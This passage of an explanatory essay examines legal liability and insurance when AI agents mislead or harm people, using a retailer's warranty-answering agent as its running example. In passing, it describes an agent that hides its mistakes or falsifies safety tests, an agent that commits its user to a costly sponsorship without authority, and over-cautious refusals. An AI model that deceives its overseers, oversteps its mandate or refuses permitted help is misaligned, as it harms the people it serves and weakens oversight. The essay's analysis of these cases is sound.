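The extended warranties support his point that care and activity overlap. Having staff answer those questions costs $20,000 and prevents $30,000 of losses, so a court could treat it as a precaution. But to prove this, a customer would need the retailer's staffing costs and its error rates for each type of warranty, and few people would pay for that evidence to recover $900. Weil's argument is therefore stronger for small losses than for deaths, where claimants have more reason to investigate and juries are less sympathetic to the developer.

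In another respect, the warranty case suits Weil's argument less well. He thinks liability matters most for bystanders, because a company's own customers can punish it by going elsewhere. But he accepts that this pressure is weaker when the harm is hard to detect, and a customer who assumes she misread her warranty has no reason to change shops.

### Damages for disasters that haven't happened

Liability of any kind deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Weil would therefore charge developers for some disasters in advance. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* summarises his theory, which uses punitive damages, the money courts award on top of compensation. If a developer's model caused a modest harm, and the same conduct also risked a disaster too large to insure, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

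For example, suppose a developer worth $5 billion trains an agent that hides its mistakes, and that this creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year. If the same behavior also causes one smaller accident a year that ends in a successful lawsuit, punitive damages of about $100 million per accident would make the developer face the full expected loss. If such an accident happens only once in ten years, the award would have to be about $1 billion.

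The size of the award would depend heavily on whether precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. The false warranty answer would probably add little to the award, because correcting a retailer's reward for closed tickets does not help prevent a catastrophe. An agent that falsified safety tests would be a better candidate for a large award.

Existing law fits this theory poorly. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and no precedent exists for basing an award on a disaster that never occurred. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change the law. Weil also discusses compulsory liability insurance for advanced AI and a safety fund that would receive part of the punitive damages.

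Weil concedes that the theory works badly if disasters happen without smaller accidents first. Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the larger danger in place. And someone has to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure. If courts can't judge whether a developer trained its model carefully, they are unlikely to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster well.

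### When a company can't pay

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in harm. It can reduce the chance to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million, or to 0.1% for $200 million.

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the $10 million programme. It leaves a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, so its expected cost is $60 million, compared with $75 million for the $50 million programme. Under a negligence rule, if a court were certain to find the $50 million programme careful enough, a developer that adopted it would owe nothing after a disaster. That programme would then cost only $50 million, so the developer would choose the safer option.

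On the same figures, the $200 million programme is best for society because it prevents far more expected harm than it costs. But neither rule would lead a self-interested developer to choose it, since doing nothing has an expected cost to the developer of only $100 million. Ramakrishnan accepts that liability can't manage such risks alone and wants regulators to oversee developers before any harm occurs.

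A small company can owe more than it owns even without a catastrophe. For example, a startup that sells support agents to dozens of shops and has $20,000 in the bank could owe $20,700 after 23 customers lose $900 each.

### Benefits the company doesn't receive

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes companies pay for all the harm they cause, although they receive only part of the benefit they create. Suppose customers value immediate answers about extended warranties at $15,000 a year, and the retailer can't charge for this. Adding the $20,000 saving in staff time brings the value of the service to $35,000, which is more than the $30,000 of losses it causes. Under strict liability the retailer would still withdraw the service, because its own $20,000 saving is less than the $30,000 it would have to pay.

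Ramakrishnan quotes the usual reply, made by both Weil and the economist Steven Shavell, that governments should combine strict liability with subsidies for valuable activities. He answers that a general subsidy for AI wouldn't change a decision about one service. The retailer could take the money and still stop answering questions about extended warranties. To fix the problem, a subsidy would have to target particular answers, and no government is likely to run such a scheme.

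That answer is convincing, but the size of the problem varies. A shop that answers quickly attracts customers, so it gets some of the benefit through higher sales. The provider of a free chatbot that helps someone recognise a serious illness may get almost none. The objection is therefore weaker for a retailer's support desk than for general medical advice.

Weil also argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, companies will still invest in it after paying for the harm it causes. If so, strict liability would not stop AI development, but companies could still withdraw particular services that are worth more than they cost.

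### Improving negligence instead

Ramakrishnan qualifies his defence of negligence liability because current law leaves some victims without a claim. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the developer ordinarily owes the customer no duty of care, because the loss is purely financial. He compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and says intelligent-sounding things about the markets. The trader isn't liable if someone follows the parrot's advice and loses money.

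He proposes two changes:

- Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that behave in ways that would be fraud, or certain other wrongs, if a human did the same.
- If an agent clearly malfunctioned, a jury could infer that the developer had been careless, without expert evidence about what it should have done.

The first change has some precedent. In 2023, New York's highest court upheld a claim that an investment bank had carelessly supervised an employee who defrauded an outsider, although the loss was purely financial. Ramakrishnan also sees a plausible case for holding a developer liable when its customer-service agent malfunctions and makes an offer that a customer relies on.

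These changes would bring negligence closer to strict liability. If they applied to whichever company could have added the first filter, they would help the 60 customers the filter would have protected. The second change would also spare those customers from having to discover the filter themselves. The other 40 would still bear their own losses.

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, also prefers to keep existing rules for most AI. He points out that an AI-enabled treadmill and an AI demolition robot don't pose the same risk, and he would use specific legislation for potential catastrophes. He also argues that no current theory of tort law can justify a separate system of strict liability for AI alone.

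Strict liability that applied only to AI could increase the harm. Suppose well-trained human clerks would give honest wrong answers that cost customers $45,000 a year, while the filtered agent's errors cost them $36,000. If the retailer must pay for the agent's errors but not for the clerks', it has an incentive to go back to clerks to avoid $36,000 a year in liability, and its customers would then lose an extra $9,000 a year. Strict liability for false statements would avoid this problem if it covered both clerks and agents.

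Some scholars would make smaller changes to the existing rules. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, concludes from an economic analysis that AI largely resembles traditional products, apart from problems such as its opacity and its benefits to outsiders. He would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law already imposes strict liability. This could help someone injured because an agent's maker trained it on bad examples, but product liability would still not cover the $900.

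### Paying twice for insurance

Companies pass the cost of liability on through higher prices, so victims pay for much of their own protection. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argued that strict liability could therefore leave victims worse off even if it made AI safer. Many victims already have health insurance, so when a company's liability insurer pays for the same injuries, people are paying for two kinds of cover.

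Strict liability can make AI safer without helping appliance owners if it raises prices by more than it lowers their health premiums. Suppose that bad safety advice from AI agents causes medical costs of $10 a year for each owner, which health insurance covers, and that strict liability reduces these costs to $8. Companies raise their prices by $11 a year to cover the $8 and the expense of lawyers and insurers. If health premiums fall by only $2, the owner pays $19 a year for protection that used to cost $10. Even if health insurers recover the whole $8 from the liability insurers and pass on the saving, she pays $11.

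This argument applies much more to injuries, such as a scald from a washing machine, than to the $900. Few people have insurance against bad advice from a shop, so strict liability would give the warranty customer cover she doesn't already have. But it would still be expensive to run. If each of the 40 remaining claims costs $300 to handle, customers as a group pay $48,000 through higher prices to get $36,000 back. They may consider that worthwhile if a sudden $900 bill would cause them serious trouble.

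The argument also assumes that companies can buy liability insurance for AI. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think concerns about this are exaggerated or unwarranted, because the market has met the need for insurance against other new forms of liability. This is a prediction, and it doesn't answer Geistfeld's objection that the insurance would cost victims too much even if companies could buy it.

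### Safety incentives and open models

Technology companies have argued that strict liability would make AI less safe. TechNet (2026), a group whose members include about 100 American businesses, wrote to a Rhode Island committee on April 1 to oppose H 8052. It argued that holding companies liable no matter how careful they are removes their incentive to invest in safety.

TechNet's argument is mostly wrong, as the two filters show. A retailer that must pay for every loss saves $54,000 by adding a $40,000 filter, whether or not a court would give it credit for its care. The argument is stronger for a company close to insolvency, which has little left to lose and can't avoid liability by taking extra care.

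Ramakrishnan raises a more serious concern, which is that liability can discourage testing. A developer that looks for problems creates evidence that victims can use to prove its model caused their losses, and it may owe punitive damages if it knew of the danger. Strict liability removes only part of this disincentive. A high error rate no longer matters as proof of carelessness, but evidence about causation becomes more valuable to victims because they need to prove little else. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer causes harm and either failed to investigate or disclose it or didn't hire independent evaluators.

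TechNet's objection about open models is also stronger than its general argument. Under H 8052, a developer that publishes a model for anyone to use could be liable for injuries caused by a version that someone else modified, even if it knew nothing about that version. Strict liability is supposed to lead the liable company to improve its product, raise its price or limit its use. A developer that gives its model away has no price to raise and little control over how people use it. A rule that made the deployer pay for false statements would largely avoid this problem, because the deployer would be liable whether it used an open model or a licensed one.

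Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could have the opposite effect by encouraging riskier open releases. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep records that link the model to a cyberattack, but if it releases the model openly, victims may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a court could treat the riskier release itself as careless. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

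### Would models refuse to answer?

Liability could also suppress true statements. Ayres and Balkin point out that it can frighten an AI program's developer, though not the program itself, and the developer can train the program to refuse whole subjects. Users would then lose information they wanted.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for the safe dose of a common medicine. If developers were liable whenever users harmed themselves with the answer, they might train their models to "clam up" far too often. He also quotes Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave and contrasts frank help with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". The passage shows that a leading developer takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how much caution liability causes.

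Suppose the retailer spends $4.50 each time its warranty agent passes a question to staff, and one in four customers who receive a false yes loses $900. A false yes then costs $225 on average. Under strict liability, the retailer would want the agent to say yes only when the chance of error is below 2%, because 2% of $225 is $4.50. If an immediate answer also saves the customer time she values at $4.50, the best threshold is 4%. The agent would therefore be too cautious when its chance of error was between 2% and 4%.

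This is a minor drawback, since the customer still gets an answer from the staff. It is more serious if the agent has nobody to consult and just tells her to read her warranty. A rule that covers only false statements would encourage such replies, because the retailer would owe nothing for an unhelpful one, even if she then paid for a repair that her warranty covered. The legislature could reduce the problem by protecting a retailer from liability if its agent quotes the relevant clause accurately and says when it is unsure what the clause means.

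Negligence can also make companies too cautious, because courts make mistakes and even a successful defence costs money. Ramakrishnan accepts this but notes that judges can dismiss weak negligence claims early. Competition discourages this caution, since customers dislike agents that won't answer. In the AA-Omniscience tests, leading models differed widely in how often they declined questions they couldn't answer correctly, so developers have some control over how cautious their models are. The tests don't show how liability would affect that caution.

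### Evidence from other industries

People can agree on all the likely effects of strict liability and still disagree about who should bear a loss that nobody caused carelessly. The other disagreements are mostly empirical, about how often courts would misjudge a developer's care, how many useful services companies would withdraw, and whether the added safety would be worth the cost of the insurance. The Rhode Island and New York bills never became law, so the evidence comes mainly from other industries.

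Vaccines provide the best support for the fear that liability suppresses useful products. Ramakrishnan cites research by Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that after Congress shielded vaccine makers from liability, research flourished, several new vaccines won approval and prices partly stabilised. But this compares one industry before and after the law changed, and other changes may have contributed. Vaccines, unlike a retailer's AI support agent, also protect people who never receive them, so their makers aren't paid for an unusually large share of the benefit.

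Other research suggests that the choice between the two rules may matter less than the economic model implies. Ramakrishnan cites several studies which found that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses in lawsuits. He also cites a study which found that private lawsuits helped to start some car recalls. Negligence may have an advantage here, because claimants have to investigate what the company did wrong, and their findings can become public. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, has alleged that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Claimants who didn't have to prove fault would have less reason to look for evidence of such conduct, though they might still do so to seek punitive damages.

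The EU's new Product Liability Directive could produce more direct evidence about injuries, because it doesn't require fault and some countries will adopt it later than others. Researchers could compare countries that have adopted it with countries that haven't, looking at how often AI agents refuse safety questions and how often people are hurt. The comparison would be imperfect because developers often release the same model across Europe and may change its behaviour everywhere at once.

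## What must a victim still prove?

Strict liability spares a victim from proving fault, but she must still prove everything else. Even if a statute made the retailer pay for every false answer its agent gives, the customer who lost $900 would have to show that:

1. the agent told her the warranty covered the repair;
2. the answer was false;
3. she reasonably relied on it;
4. relying on it caused her loss;
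5. the company she is suing is responsible for the answer.

A court normally has to find each of these more likely than not. The second is easy to prove, because anyone can read the warranty. The others depend heavily on records, most of which the companies hold.

### What the agent said

Few people save a chat with a support desk, so most customers have only their memory of it. Even a screenshot is easy to fake. The retailer's log is better evidence because it can show what the customer asked, which documents the agent retrieved and what it answered.

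*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) treats such logs as the main evidence when an AI agent causes harm. In one of its cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship he couldn't afford. Yao would have a court search the log for the step where the agent departed from the task Heyneman had set. In the warranty case, the agent probably departed from its task after it retrieved the warranty, unless the log records that it retrieved an outdated one or none at all.

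Other records help to explain the answer or to test the agent again.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | Retailer | What the agent said and which documents it had read |
| Model version and settings | Developer and retailer | Which system answered, so that an expert can test the same one |
| System prompt | Retailer | Whether the retailer's instructions encouraged a yes |
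| Test results | Both | How often the agent wrongly says yes |
| Written reasoning | Either | Whether the agent treated the repair as excluded |

Enyo Law advises lawyers to find out early which records exist and whether they can preserve them. Companies often update models and prompts, so if a customer sues a year later, nobody may be able to run the version of the agent she spoke to. A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable record, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

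Even with the same model and prompt, a replay may produce a different answer, because the model's choice of words is partly random. Suppose the agent wrongly says yes to the customer's exact question 4% of the time. An expert who asks it 50 times has a 13% chance of never seeing the false answer (0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13). The customer may therefore have received the false answer even if no replay reproduces it, and a single false reply in the replays doesn't prove that she did. Replays are much better evidence of how the agent usually answers than of what it said in one conversation.

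### Reliance and loss

The customer must show that the answer changed what she did. If she had booked the repair before she opened the chat, she didn't rely on the answer. She must also show that her reliance was reasonable, which would be harder if the agent had displayed the clause that excluded her repair or had told her to wait for staff to confirm.

She must then show what she would have done if the agent had told her the truth. If she would have paid for the repair anyway, the false answer cost her nothing. If she would have bought a similar used machine for $600, the false answer cost her about $300. Her own testimony favors her claim, so earlier evidence is more persuasive. A message from the previous week in which she turned down the same repair at $900 would be close to conclusive.

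In negligence, the victim must also prove that the missing precaution would have stopped the particular answer that harmed her. According to Enyo Law, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepts that a court may be unable to work out what would have happened otherwise, partly because nobody may be able to recover the system's reasoning afterwards. If the filter would have prevented 60 of 100 losses, and no record shows which ones, each of the 100 customers can say that it would probably have prevented hers, but if it would have prevented only 40, none of them can. Courts are often reluctant to decide cases on statistics alone, so customers might lose even in the 60-loss case. Strict liability for false statements avoids the problem because the victim doesn't have to prove what the filter would have done.

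### Which company is responsible

The customer knows the retailer's name, but she may not know who made the model, who fine-tuned it or who built the software that looks up warranties. No company in the chain sees all of it either. A rule that makes the retailer, as deployer, pay for false statements spares her from having to find out. Under a rule that depends on a defect or carelessness, she has to connect the false answer to a particular company's work. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the Taskforce thinks developers of more autonomous systems are more likely to be liable.

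Several companies may each have contributed too little to be blamed under the usual test. Suppose the developer, a software supplier and the retailer each made a careless mistake, and any two of the three mistakes would have produced the false answer. Each company can truthfully say that the customer would have received it even without that company's mistake. Mishcon de Reya explain that under English law, a claimant in this position may only have to show that a company's breach "materially contributed to the damage". Courts already allow this in some industrial disease and medical cases, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why they couldn't do so for AI. But the customer would still have to prove that each company she sues was careless.

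### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier for people injured by a product to prove their case. It could help the customer who scalded her hands after the agent said she could open her washing machine's drain filter, but it wouldn't help with the $900.

Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must require the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. She might submit the chat, the manual and her medical records, and ask for the full log, the system prompt and the results of safety tests. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the developer to present the evidence in a form she can easily understand, which matters when it consists of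 thousands of lines of machine output. The developer has a similar right to evidence from her, such as phone records showing when she read the answer.

Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that she must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. It then requires courts to presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires;
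- she shows that the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- she shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

Her best argument is probably the third, since an agent that contradicts a safety manual it can look up is arguably malfunctioning. If she proves a defect and her injury is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury. A scald is a typical result of telling people to open a hot machine. The developer would then have to show that something else caused the scald, for instance that she opened the filter before she read the answer.

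In technically difficult cases, a victim may still face excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link after disclosure. The court must then presume whichever she can't prove, provided she shows that it is likely. Article 10 doesn't specify how likely it must be, or how this standard differs from ordinary proof, so courts will have to decide. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

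These rules leave a gap when a company keeps no logs. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer without logs could argue that it hasn't failed to disclose anything. A court might not accept this from a company that deleted its logs after the customer complained, but the argument is stronger if the company never kept any. Yao would close the gap by making detailed logging part of what the law expects of a reasonable AI agent. Without such logs, the customer who didn't save her chat may be unable to show even that her claim is plausible.

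### Harm that took an unexpected path

Courts generally hold a company liable for the consequences of a false answer only if the harm is of a foreseeable kind. They limit strict liability in a similar way, to the sort of harm that made the product or activity dangerous. A developer may argue that nobody could have predicted the exact steps by which its agent caused an injury.

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. Anyone could foresee that a support agent would sometimes give false safety advice, even though nobody could have foreseen that this agent would misstate these instructions for this machine. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) proposes similarly broad categories, such as capabilities failures and misalignment, where the system pursues goals other than those people gave it. The $900 loss was foreseeable under either description, since people who hear that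 a repair is free can be expected to order it.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes a harder, hypothetical case in which an agent that runs a household's devices turns on the stove while the owner sleeps and starts a fire. Abungu, a research affiliate of the Institute for Law and AI, focuses on the first stage of an American negligence case, where a judge decides whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care at all. Oregon's courts in effect presume at this stage that the harm was foreseeable. Iowa and Nebraska start from a presumption of duty but let policy reasons override it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a judge there might dismiss the claim before it reaches a jury because nobody foresaw this particular failure.

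Abungu would leave Oregon's approach unchanged. Elsewhere, Abungu would let policy reasons override the presumption only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to national security. Courts like New York's would treat all personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as one broad category of foreseeable harm. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had taken reasonable care, or that the injury was too remote from anything it had done wrong.

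The argument rests on what Abungu calls developers' abstraction choices. Engineers define a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out the rest, as the design of a coffee machine doesn't specify where the beans come from. AI developers choose model designs that perform well even though nobody can follow how the models reach their results, and they deliberately let agents pick their own methods. On this view, developers shouldn't escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they chose.

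One objection is that nobody chose the opacity, which comes with the technology. Abungu replies that developers could use simpler designs, such as decision trees, and accept worse performance. That reply isn't convincing for a support agent, because no decision tree can hold an open-ended conversation. But a company can choose not to put an unpredictable system in charge of a stove, and that choice supports much the same conclusion. The scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object that a duty to prevent unforeseeable harm won't make anyone more careful. Abungu answers that compensating victims matters too, and that liability may lead developers to build more transparent systems.

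The proposal covers only personal injury and doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among several parties, which Yao considers a harder problem than foreseeability. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* suggests basing liability on the reason for the failure, which would require developers to document how they built their systems. That would help divide blame between companies, but the victim may also be partly to blame.

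### The customer's own carelessness

Even when victims don't have to prove that the company was at fault, their own fault can still count against them. The European Union directive allows courts to reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault. English courts can reduce damages too. Mishcon de Reya cites the Taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. Enyo Law says consumers are less likely than businesses to lose compensation this way.

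American states differ on how a victim's own fault affects a claim. Under comparative negligence, a court reduces the damages by the victim's share of the fault. Many states also award nothing to a victim whose share reaches 50%, or in other states 51%. A few keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault by the victim defeats the claim. Under these rules, the customer would recover the following amounts of the $900.

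| Her share of the fault | No bar | 50% bar | 51% bar | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $810 | $810 | $810 | $0 |
| 50% | $450 | $0 | $450 | $0 |
| 51% | $441 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

### How mock jurors divided the blame

Small changes in how jurors assign fault can therefore decide a case, and many people blame the AI system itself, which can't pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested where that blame goes. In a preregistered experiment, meaning that they published their hypotheses and methods in advance, they recruited 199 American adults online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant judged two of four cases in which neither the person who used the AI nor the company behind it intended the harm:

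- a scammer used a fan's fake recordings of an influencer to persuade her husband that she had been kidnapped, and he sent $100,000;
- a man with a kidney condition followed a friend's diet advice, part of it written by AI, despite the AI's warning to see a doctor first;
- an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers;
- an AI agent deleted business files that the victim had failed to back up.

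The participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that developed and deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Finally, the researchers taught each participant the rules for turning fault into money and asked for a third division, with a calculator showing what each party would pay or receive.

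About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. They did so more often in the cases of the novel and the deleted files, where the company had contributed to the harm. It made little difference how humanlike they considered the AI systems they used themselves.

When participants could no longer blame the AI system, its share of the fault often went to someone other than the company. Three participants first assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked novel to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. One then added the whole 15% to the company's share. Another divided it in proportion to the other parties' original shares, which raised the victim's share to 12%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and cut the company's to 30%.

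Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it against two baselines. When the baseline gives the AI system's whole share of blame to the company, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). When the baseline spreads that share proportionally, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that jurors treat victims and users harshly, because the higher one counts a proportional split as leakage. Against the proportional baseline, the victim was worse off in only 13 judgments.

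The warranty customer could fare worse than these victims. In the experiment, the victim and the user were different people, but she is both, so blame assigned to either role could reduce her award. Jurors can also blame people heavily for ignoring warnings. In the diet case, they assigned the victim 64% of the fault on average in the second round, enough for him to recover nothing in a state with either bar.

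The researchers also tested whether jurors change their findings to avoid such results. Some participants learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as contributory negligence or the 50% bar, while a comparison group learned only rules without one. The study measured whether each division of fault fell on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim, but did not measure awards.

Among participants who had learned a rule with a threshold, only 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, 3 of 131 judgments crossed the same thresholds. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but together the four rules raised the share of judgments that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6.

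None of the participants who crossed a threshold and explained themselves mentioned the rule or the money. One reduced the victim's share from 50% to 49% and called it "a small adjustment". Under the 50% bar, that change would have raised the victim's recovery on a $100,000 loss from nothing to $51,000.

The results are weak evidence that thresholds don't influence juries. The estimated effect of the 50% bar was an increase of 4.7 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point fall to a 12.5-point rise. Many participants started too far from a threshold to have much reason to cross it. The participants also didn't deliberate together, as real jurors do. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an observational study in which juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely than those in states without one to put the victim's fault above 50%.

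They recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, which would let the victim collect the whole award from any one liable party. Suppose a court found the retailer 80% at fault and the developer 20%, and the retailer had gone bankrupt. The customer could collect all $900 from the developer instead of $180. The rule wouldn't restore any damages the jury had denied her for her own share of the fault.

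## Which insurance policies pay when an AI misleads someone?

If the retailer loses in court, its insurance may pay the customer, but each policy covers only certain kinds of harm, and many don't cover harm that the policyholder expected or meant to cause. The agent has so far caused a $900 repair bill and a scald that cost $12,000 to treat. Suppose it also falsely tells a customer that the owner of a local repair shop is a convicted fraudster, and the shop sues the retailer for $50,000 in lost business.

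A single $900 claim would rarely reach an insurer, because policies that cover financial loss usually make the policyholder pay the first several thousand dollars of each claim. Insurance for the repair bill matters mainly when many misled customers sue together or when legal fees exceed the refunds.

### Policies that don't mention AI

Most commercial policies written before 2026 do not mention AI, so they may cover losses it causes. Insurance lawyers call this silent AI cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers realised their ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced. According to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology. The same AI agent can therefore cause losses that fall under different policies, or none.

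Commercial general liability (CGL) insurance is the basic policy that most American businesses buy. Its Coverage A pays for accidental bodily injury and property damage, so it would normally cover the scald. It doesn't cover the $900, because the false answer caused no injury or property damage. An insurer might dispute the scald claim if the policy excludes professional services, such as medical or legal advice. Ryan, Vance and Boley (2025), in *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims*, think such an exclusion can apply even when a machine provided the service. But telling a customer how to clean a filter is unlikely to count as a professional service.

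Coverage B pays for a list of named wrongs, including defamation and invasion of privacy, and doesn't require an accident. It would normally cover the repair shop's claim, but misleading a customer about her warranty isn't on the list. The standard form also excludes companies whose business is publishing, or providing internet search or content, from most of Coverage B, so the developer of a public chatbot may have no cover for defamation under the form that protects the retailer.

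Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance pays for financial loss from mistakes in the services a business provides, so it is the policy most likely to cover the $900. But it covers only the services the policy describes. A retailer may have described its business as selling appliances, or may not have bought E&O insurance at all. The developer is more likely to have technology E&O insurance, which could pay if the retailer sued over a badly performing model. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that even this coverage isn't guaranteed, because insurers didn't write the policies with the unpredictable output of language models in mind.

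Cyber insurance usually requires a security incident or a data breach, and nobody broke into the retailer's systems. The safeguards that cyber insurers look for are also mostly irrelevant to false answers. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that gathers evidence about AI risk for insurers, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that no standard cyber safeguard would have helped in 329 of them (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She made those judgements alone and has a product to sell, but they fit the warranty case, where stronger passwords would not have helped.

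Media liability insurance covers defamation and similar harm from published content. Some policies also cover claims from people who lost money by relying on careless content, which might include the $900. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims about how people ran the company. It wouldn't normally pay the customer, but it could apply if investors sued the company's leaders for exaggerating the agent's accuracy. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) gives securities claims over overstated AI capabilities as an example of what D&O policies may cover.

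Before any AI exclusion or dispute about intent, the retailer's position is roughly as follows.

| Policy | $900 repair bill | $12,000 scald | $50,000 defamation claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGL, Coverage A | No | Yes | No |
| CGL, Coverage B | No | No | Yes |
| E&O | Yes, if the policy describes customer support | Usually not | Sometimes |
| Cyber | No | No | Only if it includes a media section |
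| Media | Only if it covers careless content | Usually not | Yes |
| D&O | No | No | Usually not |

The developer, the retailer and any software supplier between them may each have different policies. SDV's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* predicts that their insurers will argue over who must defend a claim and whose policy pays first.

### What counts as an accident

Coverage A requires an "occurrence", which means an accident whose harm was "neither expected nor intended from the standpoint of the insured". Courts differ on whether to consider what the policyholder actually expected or what it should have expected. Ryan and colleagues cite *City of Carter Lake v. Aetna* (1979) for the second, stricter approach. Sewage from an Iowa city's system repeatedly flooded a family's basement. A federal appeals court made the insurer cover the first flood but not the later ones, because by then the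 city knew about the problem and hadn't fixed it. By the same reasoning, a retailer has a much stronger claim to coverage for the first scald caused by its AI agent's advice than for one that follows fifty complaints about unsafe advice.

A retailer that knows its agent gets 4% of safety answers wrong should still keep its cover. A supermarket knows that some shoppers will slip on its floors this year, and its policy covers their injuries anyway. If such predictions ruled out cover, liability insurance would be nearly worthless to any large business. But the retailer probably shouldn't be covered if it knows that one particular question nearly always produces dangerous advice and lets the agent keep answering it.

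The closest ruling about software went against the policyholder. In February 2026 a Delaware judge, applying California law, held that Meta's insurers didn't have to defend it against thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram had addicted and harmed children. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026) sets out the two questions the judge asked:

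1. Do the complaints allege anything other than deliberate conduct?
2. If not, do they allege some additional, unexpected event that may have caused the harm?

The answer to both was no. Meta had deliberately designed its platforms to maximise engagement, and the judge considered addiction a foreseeable result. Many of the claims alleged only negligence, as Risk Management Magazine's *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling* (2026) notes, but that didn't change the outcome.

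The retailer's insurer could argue the same about the reward for closed tickets, since the retailer chose it on purpose and false reassurance was a predictable effect. The scalded customer needs this evidence to prove carelessness, but the insurer could use it to argue that the harm was not an accident.

The ruling is open to serious criticism, though. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* notes that most courts find an occurrence when a deliberate act has an unexpected result, and questions treating software differently from other products. Every manufacturer chooses its designs deliberately, so if a deliberate choice ruled out an accident, few design defects would be covered. The judge also considered only the duty to defend and, according to Perkins Coie (2026), didn't decide whether any exclusion for intentional conduct applied. But an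 insurer that doesn't have to defend a lawsuit seldom has to pay the judgment either. In June, Meta asked the Delaware Supreme Court to review the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026).

California appeal courts have also held, in cases such as *Chatton v. National Union* (1992), that even a careless misrepresentation isn't an accident, because the speaker intends the listener to rely on it. A scalded customer in California is therefore more likely to get the retailer's insurer to pay if her claim is about how the retailer tested its agent than if it is about what the agent told her.

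### Whose mind counts?

Coverage depends partly on what "the insured" expected or knew. Under the standard CGL form, the insured includes the company, its directors and officers, and its employees while they are doing their jobs. A language model is none of these, so the scald can still be an accident from the retailer's standpoint even if the log shows that the agent read the safety warning and then contradicted it.

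Courts sometimes judge an employer's intent separately from an employee's in the same way. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), a student sued a construction company for carelessly hiring and supervising an employee who had sexually abused her at a school where the company was working. California's Supreme Court held that her injury could be an accident from the company's standpoint, even though the employee had acted deliberately. A retailer that carelessly supervised its AI agent has at least as good an argument, since the agent has no standing under the policy.

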